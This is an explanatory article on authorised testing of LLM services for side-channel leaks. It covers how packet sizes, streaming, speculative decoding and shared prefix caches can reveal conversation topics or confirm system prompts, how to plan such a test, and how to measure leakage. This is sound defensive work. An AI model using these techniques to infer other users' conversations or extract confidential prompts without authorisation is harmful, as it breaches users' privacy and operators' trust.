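# Testing deployed AI systems for side-channel leaks

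## What is a side channel in an AI service, and what is an operational security exercise?

A side channel is an observable by-product of a computation, such as its timing or the size of its messages, that reveals information the system's operators did not mean to disclose. AI services built on large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have several. For example, even when a chatbot service encrypts a conversation correctly, the timing of its network traffic can depend on the conversation's topic. An operational security exercise is an authorised test in which testers examine a running service as an adversary would, looking for information that its normal operation reveals. They don't need to break into the service, and mostly observe it to work out how much a patient outsider could infer.

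### Side channels, covert channels and direct leaks

In its 2025 security glossary entry for *side channel*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes an attacker who infers a secret from a program's "nonfunctional characteristics", such as execution time or memory use, or from incidental effects of the hardware, such as power consumption. "Nonfunctional" means anything other than the answer the program exists to produce. A chatbot exists to produce the text of its reply, so the half-second delay before the reply is nonfunctional.

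A covert channel can use the same physical effects, but on purpose. NIST defines a *covert channel* as one that two cooperating parties use to pass information in a way that violates the system's security policy. In a *covert timing channel*, the sender varies its own use of a shared resource so that the receiver notices a change in response time. For example, a program could keep a processor busy to signal a one and leave it idle to signal a zero. If a user's question happens to cause a long pause, the pause is a side channel because the user isn't trying to signal anyone. Side channels are harder to test for because the tester has to work with whatever the service emits, while the sender in a covert channel can choose a strong signal with little noise.

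A direct leak sends the content itself to the wrong party, so no inference is needed. *Penny for Your Prompts* (Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues, 2026) measured 42 chatbot platforms in May 2026 and found that 21 sent conversation titles to third-party trackers and nine sent users' prompts word for word. *Tracking Conversations* (Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026), a smaller study published that April, found that three of 20 popular chatbots sent readable conversation text to a service that records what appears on a visitor's screen. Encryption in transit doesn't prevent this, because the tracking script runs inside the user's browser, where the text is already readable. These are probably the first leaks to check in a privacy audit, but they are a different problem from side channels and have a much simpler remedy, which is to remove the script or stop giving it the text.

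### Before language models

Cryptographers were the first to deal with side channels, in hardware. An older glossary entry, NIST's *Side-Channel Attack*, covers only leaks from a physical cryptosystem, through timing, power consumption, and electromagnetic and acoustic emissions. A chip's supply current varies with the data it handles. *Side-channel Attacks*, an overview by the engineers' association IEEE, explains that the field around the chip carries the same signal, so an attacker can use a nearby probe instead of a wire on the power supply. Timing attacks need only a clock. If a program compares a typed password with the real one letter by letter and stops at the first mismatch, a guess with the right first letter takes slightly longer to fail, so an attacker can work out the password one letter at a time. In cryptography, attackers usually wanted a secret key. Later attacks targeted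 shared computers, where one program can learn what another has recently touched from the speed of its own memory accesses. A 2014 attack called FLUSH+RELOAD did this through a processor's cache, its small store of recently used data. Encrypted web traffic also leaks, and Wikipedia's *Side-channel attack* credits researchers from Microsoft Research and Indiana University with a warning about it. If a website answers each menu choice with a page of a different size, an observer can tell the choice from the size. When a chatbot replies in hundreds of small messages, an observer has many more sizes to examine.

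### The path of one request

Suppose a user types a question about a medical symptom into a chatbot. The browser encrypts the question with TLS, the standard protocol for secure web connections, before sending it. TLS hides the text but does little to hide its length. In its account of an attack it named Whisper Leak, Microsoft explains that, leaving compression aside, the encrypted message is as long as the original plus a constant. Someone on the network who sees *n* + *c* bytes can subtract the constant *c* to get the original length, *n*. Block ciphers obscure the length slightly by rounding it up, for example to a multiple of 16 bytes, but stream ciphers don't round. The user's internet provider, or anyone else on the network path, can record the size, direction and time of every packet.

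At the provider's end, the request joins a queue for the serving engine, the software that runs the model. Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Where the Savings Go*, found the same loop in the code and documentation of the mainstream engines: the engine picks a batch of requests, runs the model once over the batch, releases the outputs and starts again. Each step has a budget counted in tokens, the units of text (often a word or part of one) that the model reads and writes. In vLLM, an open-source engine, the default budget is between 2,048 and 16,384 tokens, depending on memory. Requests normally enter in order of arrival, and the engine never idles while work is waiting. Other tenants, meaning other customers or accounts on the same service, can observe the load because the work ahead of them delays their own requests, but they cannot see the medical question itself.

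When the request's turn comes, the model reads the whole prompt, a stage called prefill. It computes intermediate results for every token, known as the KV cache, and uses them to write each word of the reply. Longer prompts take longer to read, so the time to first token, the delay between sending a request and receiving the first piece of the reply, gives a rough indication of how much the model had to read. That includes text the user never typed, such as an application's standing instructions (the system prompt) or documents the application looked up. Both the sender and an observer on the network can measure this delay, although queueing and ordinary network jitter make it a less precise guide to prompt length.

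Many prompts begin the same way, because an application may put the same two pages of instructions before every question. Engines therefore keep a prefix cache, which stores intermediate results for the opening of a prompt and reuses them when a later prompt begins identically. Sun and Xiao describe how vLLM splits a prompt into blocks of 16 tokens and computes a key for each block from its own tokens and the previous block's key. It matches a new prompt block by block from the start until the first difference, and the model computes only the rest. Because each key depends on the one before it, changing one word in the first block prevents all later blocks from matching. Stored blocks can remain after the request ends; providers describe retention periods from about five minutes to 24 hours.

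A cache match makes the reply start sooner. If tenants share a cache, one can time replies to learn that another has recently sent a particular text. Commercial services therefore limit sharing to one organisation, workspace or account, and vLLM accepts a cache salt, an extra value in the key that restricts reuse to requests from the same trust domain. A tenant can also check the usage fields, status codes and billing records for its own requests, any of which could differ between a match and a miss.

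Next the model generates its answer one token at a time, a stage called decode. It adds each token to the text so far and uses the result to produce the next. The total time roughly tracks the length of the reply, which can reveal something about its content. Microsoft's list of earlier attacks includes a 2024 attack by Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie that used only the number of output tokens. That number can vary with the target language of a translation or the category a classifier picks.

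Writing one token per pass is slow, so many services use speculative decoding. A method that takes little compute guesses the next few tokens, and the main model checks them all in one pass and keeps those it accepts. After "the United States of", the guess is probably right and the text moves ahead several tokens at once, but at an unusual surname the guesses fail and it moves ahead only about one. The number of accepted guesses therefore depends on the text, and it affects how much the server has ready to send after each step. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a survey, treats this as a leak through traffic patterns, in which timing may play a part but packet sizes and the boundaries between steps can also reveal the count.

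The last of these is streaming, which means sending a reply piece by piece as the model produces it. Users like it because they can start reading at once, but it also exposes the engine's internal timing on the network. If the server sent the finished reply all at once, an observer would have one length and one delay to work with. A 300-token reply streamed one token per message gives the observer about 300 lengths and nearly as many gaps between messages. Researchers have used such sequences to infer the lengths of individual tokens and the topics of conversations. Padding, which adds extra bytes to hide a message's true length, removes part of this signal but increases traffic.

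Batching, prefix caches, speculative decoding and streaming all exist to save money or waiting time. An engine that does less work when the text allows it will usually finish sooner, and someone may be able to notice. These leaks are hard to remove because the provider often has to give up some of the speed.

### Where the observer sits

Saying that a service "leaks" means little without saying who could observe the leak. The observer position is where the assumed adversary is located and what it can see from there. Most tests assume one of four positions.

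| Observer position | Who might hold it | What it can see | What it cannot see directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network path | An internet provider, someone on the local network or the same Wi-Fi | Addresses at both ends; size, direction and timing of encrypted packets | The text of prompts and replies |
| Another customer account | Anyone who can sign up for the service | Its own requests only: when each piece arrives, the content, usage fields, status codes, headers, bills | Other tenants' requests and traffic |
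| The same machine | A program or virtual machine on shared hardware; a person with a probe | Traces in shared processor caches; with equipment, power draw and electromagnetic fields | The contents of another program's memory |
| The provider's own staff | Operators and administrators | In an ordinary service, potentially the prompts and replies themselves; in a confidential-computing service, timing, message sizes and other activity around the protected hardware | In a confidential-computing service, the protected text |

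An observer's position affects how much work they have to do as well as what they can see. A network observer can passively record real users' traffic, and the users have no way of noticing. An observer with a customer account needs no access to anyone's network, but has to send requests, pay for them and stay within the provider's rate limits.

When the provider's systems handle prompts in readable form, an employee with the right permissions has little use for a side channel, and access rules and logs protect the prompts. Side channels matter for staff when the service runs in a trusted execution environment, which is hardware isolation meant to keep data secret even from the machine's operator. The provider of such a service promises customers that they need not trust its staff, so a test has to consider staff as adversaries.

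### What can leak

Users have the most obvious stake, because an observer might learn the topic of a prompt or some of the text of the prompt or reply. *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs*, a February 2026 post on security writer Bruce Schneier's blog, collects the abstracts of three papers on such attacks. The attacks could reveal conversation topics, the user's language and, when the attacker actively interfered with open-source systems, phone and credit card numbers. An observer often doesn't need a side channel to identify the user. An internet provider already knows which subscriber is connected, and the leak reveals what that subscriber asked about.

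Companies that build applications on a model also have secrets. Their system prompts may contain business rules they want to keep private, and their applications may add retrieved documents, such as internal manuals or customer files, to the prompt. Both pass through prefill and may be stored in a prefix cache. One paper on Schneier's list also describes the leak of a confidential datastore that a speculative decoder uses to make its guesses.

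A side channel can leak information about the provider's model, such as which model is answering, its architecture (how it is built), or its weights (the learned numbers that make it work). Response speed depends partly on the model and hardware, so it can hint at which model is answering. Weights are much harder to extract and generally require an observer with closer access to the system. *SparSEEty* (2026), a paper on extracting tokens from language-model servers, cites earlier research on such leaks, including a 2024 paper on stealing weights from neural networks inside trusted execution environments and a 2020 paper on reverse-engineering networks from the timing of their arithmetic.

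Confirming a guess is also much easier than reading an unknown text. Sun and Xiao use the term "membership" for the basic question of whether a particular text is in the cache. Learning that it is does not let an observer extract arbitrary prompts, which takes many probes while the victim's text remains stored. But when there are few plausible texts, as with a standard form whose only blank is a diagnosis, testing them one by one comes close to reading the victim's text.

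### Operational security as a discipline

Operational security, which official documents call operations security or OPSEC, is a military practice. NIST's *operations security (OPSEC)* entry defines it as a process for denying adversaries information about capabilities and intentions by controlling "generally unclassified evidence" of sensitive activity. Packet sizes are evidence of this kind, as is a ship's catering order, which isn't classified but may let someone who counts the meals work out how many people are aboard.

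The operations security process has five steps: identify the critical information, analyse the threats, analyse the vulnerabilities, assess the risks and apply countermeasures. According to the Department of Defense's *DoD Operations Security (OPSEC) Program Manual* (2008), the steps need not follow that order, but an analysis must include all of them. The manual also recommends that the people who plan and carry out a mission identify its critical information by asking what an adversary would want to know.

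For a medical chatbot, the critical information might be that a certain user asked about a certain disease. The threat could be somebody who records traffic on a clinic's Wi-Fi. The vulnerability would be that replies are streamed one token at a time without padding. To assess the risk, a tester would estimate how often that observer would guess correctly, given all the other conversations on the network, and how much a correct guess would harm the patient. The countermeasure might be to pad the replies. The risk step is easy to skip, but it keeps testers from treating every measurable difference as an emergency.

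Military operational security exercises also involve measurement. *OPSEC SURVEY PLANNING PHASE*, US joint guidance available from FAS, suggests monitoring one's own signals and simulating the enemy's capabilities in a laboratory. It notes that outside organisations usually do this work.

### The kinds of exercise

A search for side channels can fit into several existing kinds of security exercise. In a penetration test, according to one of the definitions in NIST's *penetration testing* entry, assessors try to circumvent or defeat a system's security features, usually under specific constraints. A red-team exercise is broader: NIST's *red team exercise* defines it as a simulated attempt, under real-world conditions, to compromise an organisation's missions or business processes, so it tests people and procedures as well as software. According to the government control text that ATO Pathways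 reproduces, penetration testing may happen mainly in a laboratory, while a red team may also try email, telephone calls or looking over someone's shoulder.

In a commissioned assessment, the provider hires an outside firm under contract to examine a named system on agreed terms and report what it finds. They agree beforehand how much the testers will be told. IEEE's *Penetration Testing* distinguishes black-box tests, in which testers receive only the identity of the target, from white-box tests, in which they receive full documentation and source code. It places grey-box tests, in which testers perhaps have an ordinary user account, between the two. When testing for side channels, white-box testers can see in the code that two tenants share a cache, and may find in a day what an outsider would need months to discover, but their success is weaker evidence of how hard the outsider's job would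 be.

A bug bounty leaves open who does the testing. NIST's *bug bounty* entry describes it as a way of compensating individuals who report errors, flaws or faults that might allow a security breach. CISA (2024), the US federal cybersecurity agency, supports a scheme for civilian agencies in which each agency sets and funds its own rewards. Whether a side channel counts as a flaw depends on the programme's rules, because a side channel can arise from a system working as intended. A speculative decoder, for example, is designed to send more tokens when the text is predictable.

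Penetration testers who look for side channels may have no security feature to defeat, because information can leak even when TLS encrypts properly and account permissions hold. Their test therefore needs to state which secret should stay hidden from which observer. It also needs permission, because recording a stranger's traffic is surveillance, even if the tester uses the same method as in an exercise on their own account.

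## How is such an exercise planned?

Reply times and message sizes vary in every running service, so testers without a plan will always find something that looks like a leak. A useful plan specifies one piece of information, one observer, and, in advance, which result would show that the observer can learn that information. It also records who has given permission and when the testers must stop.

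Doctors at a hypothetical hospital type questions into an assistant in their web browsers. The hospital's server puts a system prompt of about 2,000 tokens in front of each question and forwards both to a rented model service, which has many other customers. The hospital wants to know (a) whether someone on its network path can tell that a conversation is about HIV, and (b) whether another customer can confirm the wording of its system prompt.

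Both questions call for a two-world test. The testers compare what the observer sees when the secret is present with what it sees when they have replaced the secret and kept everything else the same. The hospital's plan might look like this, with invented numbers:

| | (a) Diagnosis | (b) System prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Observer | Someone recording the ward's Wi-Fi | Another customer of the model service |
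| Budget | A login to the assistant; two weeks; 20,000 practice conversations and 20,000 test conversations | Two test accounts in separate organisations; five days; 3,000 requests in all |
| World 1: secret present | A scripted question about HIV | The account playing the hospital sends an invented prompt; 30 seconds later the observer sends the same prompt |
| World 2: secret replaced | The same question about one of 99 other diagnoses, worded to the same length | The hospital account sends a different prompt of equal length; the observer sends the first one |
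| What the observer records | Size, direction and time of packets | Time to first token; usage fields for its own requests |
| Check that the test can find a leak (positive control) | A copy of the assistant that adds a few bytes to each piece of an HIV reply | The hospital account sends one prompt twice; the second reply should start sooner |
| Check for false findings (negative control) | Practice recordings with the diagnoses shuffled at random | Two batches of World 2, which should look alike |
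| Counts as a leak | The observer finds at least 10 of the 200 HIV conversations among the 20,000, with at most one wrong alarm for every nine right ones | Over 400 new prompts in each world, the observer answers "present" at least 10 percentage points more often in World 1 |

### The secret and the observer

"Patient data" is too broad a secret to test, because a tester can't switch it on and off. The tester can set whether a conversation concerns HIV, a yes-or-no fact whose disclosure could seriously harm a patient. Priorities differ for other services. When OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, announced its Gen AI Red Teaming Guide, it advised focusing on prompt injection (hostile instructions in a model's input) for a public chatbot, and on data leakage for a system that handles sensitive intellectual property. The hospital cares about its system prompt partly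 because the prompt contains safety instructions. According to AATMF, an independent catalogue of attacks on AI systems, someone who recovers a system prompt learns which safety instructions to get around.

The hospital also has to specify which part of the network path it means, because a reply crosses two connections, one from the model service to the hospital's server and another from that server to the doctor's laptop. Someone on the ward's Wi-Fi sees a single laptop's traffic and may know who is using it. On the connection to the model service, all the doctors' conversations come from one server, so each is harder to link to a person. The packets may also differ between the two connections. If the model service pads its messages and the hospital's server unpacks them before passing on the text, the padding may not reach the ward.

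The plan covers only the Wi-Fi, so the hospital should list the outer connection as untested. OWASP's *AI security testing*, a chapter of its AI Exchange guide, recommends listing what was not tested when testing AI agents and document retrieval, on the grounds that a gap in coverage is itself a finding.

The plan sets the observer's budget, meaning the resources they can use, such as accounts, infrastructure and requests. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, includes a "Resource Development" stage in which adversaries create, buy or steal accounts and infrastructure. An observer who can repeat a measurement can average out the noise, so a timing difference that is undetectable in ten requests may be obvious in ten thousand. A negative result therefore applies only to observers with no more than the planned budget.

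The hospital gives its Wi-Fi observer a login to the assistant so that they can record practice conversations on known topics. The login makes the attack easier, so if the observer fails, an outsider with the same recordings but no login would probably fail too. But success wouldn't show whether an outsider could do the same.

### Making the two worlds differ only in the secret

"HIV infection" and "heart failure" are both 13 characters long, so a scripted question can switch from one to the other without changing the length of the encrypted request. Any difference the observer finds must then come from the way the service answers. The testers also run the two kinds of conversation in random order. If they recorded every HIV conversation on Monday and every heart failure conversation on Tuesday, the program that sorts the recordings could score well just by telling the two days apart.

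The system-prompt test is easy to spoil because the observer's own probe can go into the prefix cache. If the testers reused a prompt, the observer might detect its own earlier copy and mistake it for a leak. Each trial therefore needs a prompt that nobody has sent before, with new wording from the first line, because serving engines match prompts from the beginning.

The meaning of a positive result also depends on the prompt the testers use in World 2. If that prompt is unrelated, a positive result shows that the observer can confirm a guess at the whole text, or at least at a long opening. To find out whether the observer can confirm a single word, the testers would change only that word. vLLM uses 16-token blocks, so the hospital's prompt would fill 125 of them. Changing a word in the last block would leave the other 124 matching, and the reply would start almost as soon as before. The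 observer would probably learn that most of the guess was right but nothing about the final sentence.

### Planted secrets and the testers' own accounts

The testers write all the HIV questions themselves and send invented system prompts. These are planted secrets, known texts that testers put into the system so that they can check a claimed leak. When the observer guesses "HIV", the testers check the guess against their script. With a real patient, they would have to open a medical record, which would disclose the fact that the exercise was supposed to protect.

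Testers use their own accounts because they can't ask a stranger to repeat a question with "heart failure" in it, and because a leak between two test accounts exposes only invented text. Since the same team plays both the hospital and its adversary, one person or program should plant the secrets and another should guess them without seeing the list.

The disadvantage of scripted conversations is that they are tidier than real ones. Doctors make typing errors, change the subject and ask follow-up questions, which could give the observer more clues or hide existing ones. The testers can make the scripts more realistic by asking a few doctors to write questions about fictional patients in their own words.

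### Controls

If the observer finds nothing, either the service doesn't leak or the test couldn't have detected the leak. A positive control helps to tell these apart. OWASP's chapter, for example, includes one in its test of whether a document-search system enforces access permissions. The testers give Group A sole access to a document, then run the same query as a member of the group and as an outsider. They first confirm that the member retrieves part of the document, because otherwise a bad query could make a broken permission system look sound. They then check whether the outsider received any of it.

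In the cache test, the hospital account acts as the group member. If it sends the same prompt twice and the second response takes at least as long to start as the first, the testers can't detect a cache match with this budget, and a negative result between the two accounts is only weak evidence that they don't share a cache. Even when this control works, the service may send different accounts to different machines, each with its own cache, so the testers should spread their trials over several days and different times of day.

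OWASP also recommends running the document-search checks against a deliberately vulnerable system to confirm that they detect violations. The hospital's altered copy of the assistant serves this purpose in the diagnosis test. The copy should add only a few extra bytes, because a test that catches only obvious leaks isn't much use.

The negative controls catch the opposite mistake. The testers shuffle the diagnoses in the practice recordings, which leaves nothing to learn, so an observer trained on them should do no better than chance. If it does better, something other than the diagnosis is revealing the answer, perhaps a duplicate recording in both the practice and test sets.

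### Deciding in advance what counts as a leak

One recorded conversation gives the testers hundreds of sizes and intervals to compare. If they try twenty unrelated comparisons and accept any result that chance would produce one time in twenty, they should expect about one false discovery. They therefore tune the observer's method on practice data, then fix the method, the number of trials and the threshold before they look at the test data.

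An observer can miss 190 of the 200 HIV conversations and still succeed in the diagnosis test, because an observer who rarely flags a conversation but is almost never wrong can do a lot of harm. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) tested a traffic attack with as many as 10,000 unrelated conversations for each one on the target topic. For many models, every conversation the attack flagged was on the target topic, although it found only 5–20% of the conversations on that topic. The attack would have seemed weak if it had been scored only on the share of target conversations it found.

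The plan also needs a third verdict, "inconclusive", for when a control fails. The hospital should publish the rates behind each verdict. OWASP recommends reporting how often a finding reproduces rather than a single pass or fail, because language models behave differently from run to run.

### Permission, stopping rules and captured data

Testers call the written terms of an exercise its rules of engagement. The hospital can authorise the diagnosis test on its own Wi-Fi if the testers record traffic only from their own laptops. The provider's terms still apply to the 40,000 scripted conversations. The hospital can't authorise the system-prompt test alone, because the cache belongs to the model provider and holds other customers' data. The provider has to agree in writing or run a bug bounty whose rules allow such a test. Researchers at Ben Gurion University had shown how to infer the text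 of encrypted chatbot replies, and Cloudflare worked with them through its public bug bounty, then changed its own AI services.

The provider's security team should know about the test beforehand. AATMF's *Side Channel Leakage* recommends that providers watch for repeated queries that differ in one detail, and for clients that read a reply's metadata but not its text. Both checks would flag the hospital's cache test. If the provider also wants to test its monitoring, it can tell one manager and not the rest of the team.

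The testers must stop at once if they receive text from any account other than their own, or if the service slows down for other customers. They must also stop once they have enough evidence of a leak. For example, in *KV Cache Timing Side-Channel in Multi-Tenant LLMs*, a public self-test of cache timing, obormot checked only whether the timing signal existed and left the recovery of whole prompts out of scope. For the hospital, confirming planted prompts is enough, so nobody needs to try to guess another customer's prompts.

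The simplest way to protect the captured data is to collect less of it. The capture software can discard every packet that doesn't belong to a test laptop and record the size, direction and time of the rest without their encrypted contents. The plan should name who may read the recordings and the date they will delete them. The trained program needs the same care, though people may overlook it. If the diagnosis test succeeds, the testers will have a working detector for HIV conversations on that ward.

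### Staging or production?

A staging copy is a separate installation for testing. It contains no real patient data, and testers can turn features such as the cache on and off or read the server's logs. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a US government catalogue of safeguards, says that organisations can reduce risk by testing with dummy data. If they use live data instead, they must approve and document its use, and protect the test environment as strictly as the data requires.

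Testing on a staging copy can overstate or understate a leak. On a quiet server, the observer may see a small timing difference that ordinary traffic would hide. But a copy with only one customer can't leak between customers, and it may lack the equipment that splits or delays messages in production. For its prompt-injection tests, OWASP's chapter recommends using the same model versions, prompts, permissions and configuration as in production. NIST's catalogue has a similar optional provision for measuring covert channels in the system's operational environment. An older edition, which STIG Viewer reproduces, explicitly contrasts this with measurement in a development environment.

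The hospital can copy its own server but not the rented service. It could install an open-source engine and test that, as obormot did on a laptop and then on a rented graphics card running vLLM. This would show that the engine can leak, but the provider may have configured its own engine to keep customers apart. The testers should probably run the whole plan in staging first, where mistakes do less harm, and then repeat it against the live service at both quiet and busy hours. They should record the date and the model version, since the provider may later change the service.

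### What current guidance says about side channels

The AI Exchange chapter sets out eight steps for a security test: define the scope, understand the system, identify threats, develop attack scenarios, run them, assess the risks, fix what matters most, and retest. The hospital could follow these steps, but the chapter doesn't mention side channels. It focuses on attacks made through the model's input and leaves conventional penetration testing to other guides. The Wi-Fi observer sends the model nothing, so a tester relying on this chapter alone would have no reason to consider that person. The chapter also rates ten open-source testing tools, as of September 2024, and marks none of them as covering leaks of model input.

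OWASP's *Runtime conventional security threats*, another chapter of the same guide, does discuss side channels, but under theft of the model. It warns that attackers can learn about a model's structure or parameters from response times, power consumption or electromagnetic emissions, and suggests random delays and physical shielding. Its passage on leaks of users' input doesn't mention side channels. That passage recommends access control, encryption and short retention, but the hospital could do all three and still fail its diagnosis test.

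OWASP's better-known list of risks, the Top 10 for LLM Applications, now seems to cover side channels. OWASP (2026) published a new edition on August 3. According to Versa Networks' *The New OWASP GenAI Top 10 and Why Network Security Matters*, the entry on sensitive information disclosure now explicitly includes side channels such as token length and timing. Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* gives a similar account and adds cache-hit behaviour, which would bring both of the hospital's questions under the entry. Both summaries come from vendors, and Versa Networks has an interest in presenting the risk as a network problem.

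AATMF has the most direct description, in an entry that lists token counts, delays, packet sizes, speculative decoding and cache timing. It links the entry to the MITRE ATLAS technique AML.T0024, but that classification is AATMF's own, and MITRE may describe the technique differently.

NIST's catalogue approaches the problem through the older field of covert channels. CSF Tools' *SC-31* reproduces the relevant control, under which an organisation looks for possible covert storage or timing channels in a system and estimates their maximum bandwidth, the most information they could carry per second. In a storage channel, the sender changes something that the receiver can look up, such as whether a file exists. Optional additions cover testing whether the channels are exploitable and reducing their bandwidth. SC-31 is not in any of NIST's standard sets of controls for low-, moderate- or high-impact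 systems, so an organisation has to choose to add it. The catalogue also has a control called "Information Leakage", but the text in Open Security Architecture's *PE-19 Information Leakage* covers only electromagnetic signals.

A hospital could borrow SC-31's method of listing the channels and then measuring them on the live system. But bandwidth is a poor guide to the harm, because a single bit can reveal whether a patient's conversation concerns HIV. Bandwidth is more useful for guarding against a spy who wants to smuggle out files, where a channel that carries one bit an hour would hardly be a concern.

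## How is leakage measured?

When an exercise ends, the testers have either a list of right and wrong guesses or two sets of measurements, one from each world. They can summarise these results in several ways, and two common summaries can give opposite rankings of the same two leaks. Which summary to use depends on the decision the hospital or the provider has to make, and often on how rare the secret is.

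In the hospital's diagnosis test, the observer runs a program called a detector on 20,000 recorded conversations, 200 of which are about HIV. The detector flags the conversations it classifies as being about HIV. Its *recall* is the share of the HIV conversations that it flags, and its *false-alarm rate* is the share of the other conversations that it flags. Accuracy, the share of all conversations it classifies correctly, is nearly useless here because a detector that never flags anything is right about 19,800 of the 20,000, or 99%.

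### Balanced accuracy

Balanced accuracy avoids this problem by averaging the recall of each class:

balanced accuracy = (recall for class 1 + … + recall for class *C*) / *C*

The program that never flags anything has a recall of 0% for HIV and 100% for everything else, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, no better than tossing a coin. Balanced accuracy shows how well a classifier would tell the classes apart if they were all equally common. It is a suitable measure when no class is rare, as in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether encrypted traffic reveals which of ten models wrote a reply. It can badly mislead when the observer is looking for one rare topic.

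### Precision and the base rate

*Precision* is the share of alarms that are right:

precision = true alarms / (true alarms + false alarms)

Suppose a network carries 1,000,000 ordinary conversations and 100 on the target topic, and an observer can choose between two detectors.

| | Sensitive detector | Cautious detector |
|---|---|---|
| Target conversations flagged, of 100 | 99 | 20 |
| Ordinary conversations flagged, of 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 10 |
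| Recall | 99% | 20% |
| False-alarm rate | 1% | 0.001% |
| Balanced accuracy | 99% | about 60% |
| Precision | about 1% | about 67% |

The sensitive detector scores far higher on balanced accuracy, but someone who acted on its alarms would wrongly accuse about a hundred people for each correct accusation. Two in three of the cautious detector's alarms are correct, so it is more dangerous for the people it flags.

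For a recall *R*, a false-alarm rate *F* and *r* ordinary conversations for each target,

precision = *R* / (*R* + *rF*)

*Optimizing Precision for Open-World Website Fingerprinting* (2018), a paper on guessing which web pages people visit, calls 1/(1 + *r*) the base rate and argues that recall alone gives no information about how well such an attack works on real traffic. For example, the sensitive detector's precision is 99% with equal numbers of target and ordinary conversations. On the hospital's test set, with 99 other conversations for each one about HIV, it would raise 198 true and 198 false alarms, so its precision would be 50%. At 10,000 to one, its precision would fall to 1%.

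The hospital's own threshold has the same weakness. An observer who finds ten HIV conversations with one false alarm meets it, with 91% precision. But if the real ward has 1,000 other conversations for each one about HIV, the same observer's precision drops to about 50%. The hospital should therefore estimate how often its doctors ask about HIV and recalculate precision for that rate.

A detector with low recall can still catch people, because they return to the same subject. If a doctor asks ten questions about one patient's HIV, a detector with 20% recall has an 89% chance of flagging at least one, assuming its misses are independent. The 2018 paper makes the same argument about repeated visits to a web page. It also points out that an attacker can trivially lower the false-alarm rate by discarding alarms at random. This lowers recall in the same proportion and leaves precision unchanged.

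A rare secret also makes the testers' job harder, because they have to show that the false-alarm rate is tiny. If they see no false alarms in *n* independent trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. To establish a rate below 0.001%, they would need about 300,000 ordinary conversations without a false alarm. *Whisper Leak* projects its 10,000-to-one results from at most 11,716 ordinary questions per model. Even if none of those had raised an alarm, the true rate could be 0.026%, and precision at 20% recall could be as low as 7%. Sun and Xiao had one false positive in 782 trials of their cache attack. They conservatively calculate that a positive answer is right with probability at least 0.62 if one candidate text in 100 is in the cache, and at least 0.14 if one in 1,000 is.

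### Area under the precision-recall curve

Most detectors give each conversation a score, and the observer chooses how high a score must be to raise an alarm. Lowering that threshold finds more targets and usually adds false alarms. Testers can plot precision against recall for every threshold and summarise the detector by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is 1 for a perfect detector.

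AUPRC is useful for comparing detectors before choosing a threshold, but its chance level is the share of targets in the test set. A detector that guesses at random scores about 0.5 when half the conversations are targets and about 0.01 on the hospital's recordings, so an AUPRC of 0.6 is only slightly better than chance in the first case but alarmingly high in the second. AUPRC also averages over thresholds that a real observer might never use. A surveillance agency that wants a short, reliable list needs only the low-recall end of the curve, where two detectors with the same AUPRC may differ widely. Testers should also report precision at one or two stated levels of recall.

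### Closed-world and open-world tests

In a closed-world test, every case the observer meets belongs to one of the classes in the classifier's training data. In an open-world test, the observer also meets cases outside those classes and has to reject them. The hospital's diagnosis test is closed-world if the same 100 diagnoses appear in the practice and test recordings. Doctors on a real ward also ask about drug doses, discharge letters and holiday rotas, and a detector that was not trained on discharge-letter traffic might flag all of it. The testers can make the test open-world by adding subjects to the test recordings that they kept out of the practice recordings.

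Pouryousef and colleagues state that their setting is closed, and they assume that the observer can cleanly separate the traffic into conversations. Both assumptions help the attacker. Researchers who study website fingerprinting, in which an observer guesses which site someone is visiting from the pattern of encrypted packets, have argued for years about how much such assumptions inflate their results.

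*Reality Check for Tor Website Fingerprinting in the Open World* (Shadbeh, Khajavi and Wang, 2026) tested attacks that identify web pages from the timing and direction of traffic on Tor, a network that hides its users' destinations. The researchers ran one of Tor's entry relays and recorded strangers' traffic, without keeping their addresses or learning which sites they visited. They mixed in visits that their own computers made to a set of monitored pages. The best attack had a precision of 0.956 and a recall of 0.922 when about 9% of the visits were to monitored pages. An earlier evaluation on real Tor traffic had found much lower accuracy. Shadbeh and colleagues attribute this partly to its training data, which unnecessarily handicapped the attacker by labelling whole websites rather than individual pages.

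The result is good evidence that an attack can work amid real background traffic, but even an open-world result applies only at the base rate used in the test. The reported figures imply a false-alarm rate of about 0.4%. If only one visit in about 1,000 were to a monitored page and the attacker kept the same threshold, precision would fall to roughly 18%.

### One-shot advantage

For the system-prompt test, the hospital wants to know whether the provider keeps two customers apart. The base rate doesn't matter for that decision, and one-shot advantage leaves it out. Sun and Xiao use it for a single probe of a cache:

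advantage = P(observer answers "present" when the text is there) − P(observer answers "present" when it is not)

Advantage is the recall minus the false-alarm rate. An observer who always answers "present" gets 1 − 1 = 0, and one who is always right gets 1. With two worlds, advantage also equals twice the balanced accuracy, minus one. An advantage of 0.98 means the observer can tell the worlds apart almost perfectly, but if the text is rare, most positive answers may still be wrong.

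Different observers may use different decision rules, so it helps to know how well the best possible rule would do. Suppose the observer sorts the delay before a reply into three groups, with these invented probabilities:

| Delay | Text in the cache | Text not in the cache | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.6 | 0.2 | +0.4 |
| Medium | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Long | 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.4 |

The best rule is to answer "present" whenever the delay is more likely with the text in the cache. Here that means short delays, and the advantage is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. The *total variation distance* between two probability distributions *P* and *Q* is half the sum of the absolute differences:

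TV(*P*, *Q*) = ½ Σ |*P*(*x*) − *Q*(*x*)|

In the example, that is ½ × (0.4 + 0 + 0.4) = 0.4 again. The two values always agree because each column adds up to 1, so the positive and negative differences cancel. The best rule's value is the sum of the positive differences, which is half the total absolute difference.

Testers don't know the true probabilities, so they try a rule and measure its advantage. The total variation distance is at least that large, give or take sampling error, but it could be much larger because a cleverer observer might use different information. In one of Sun and Xiao's experiments, a rule that used only the probe's own delay had an advantage of 0.07, so a provider that tested only that rule might have declared the service safe. A rule that used the requests queued behind the probe had an advantage of 0.987.

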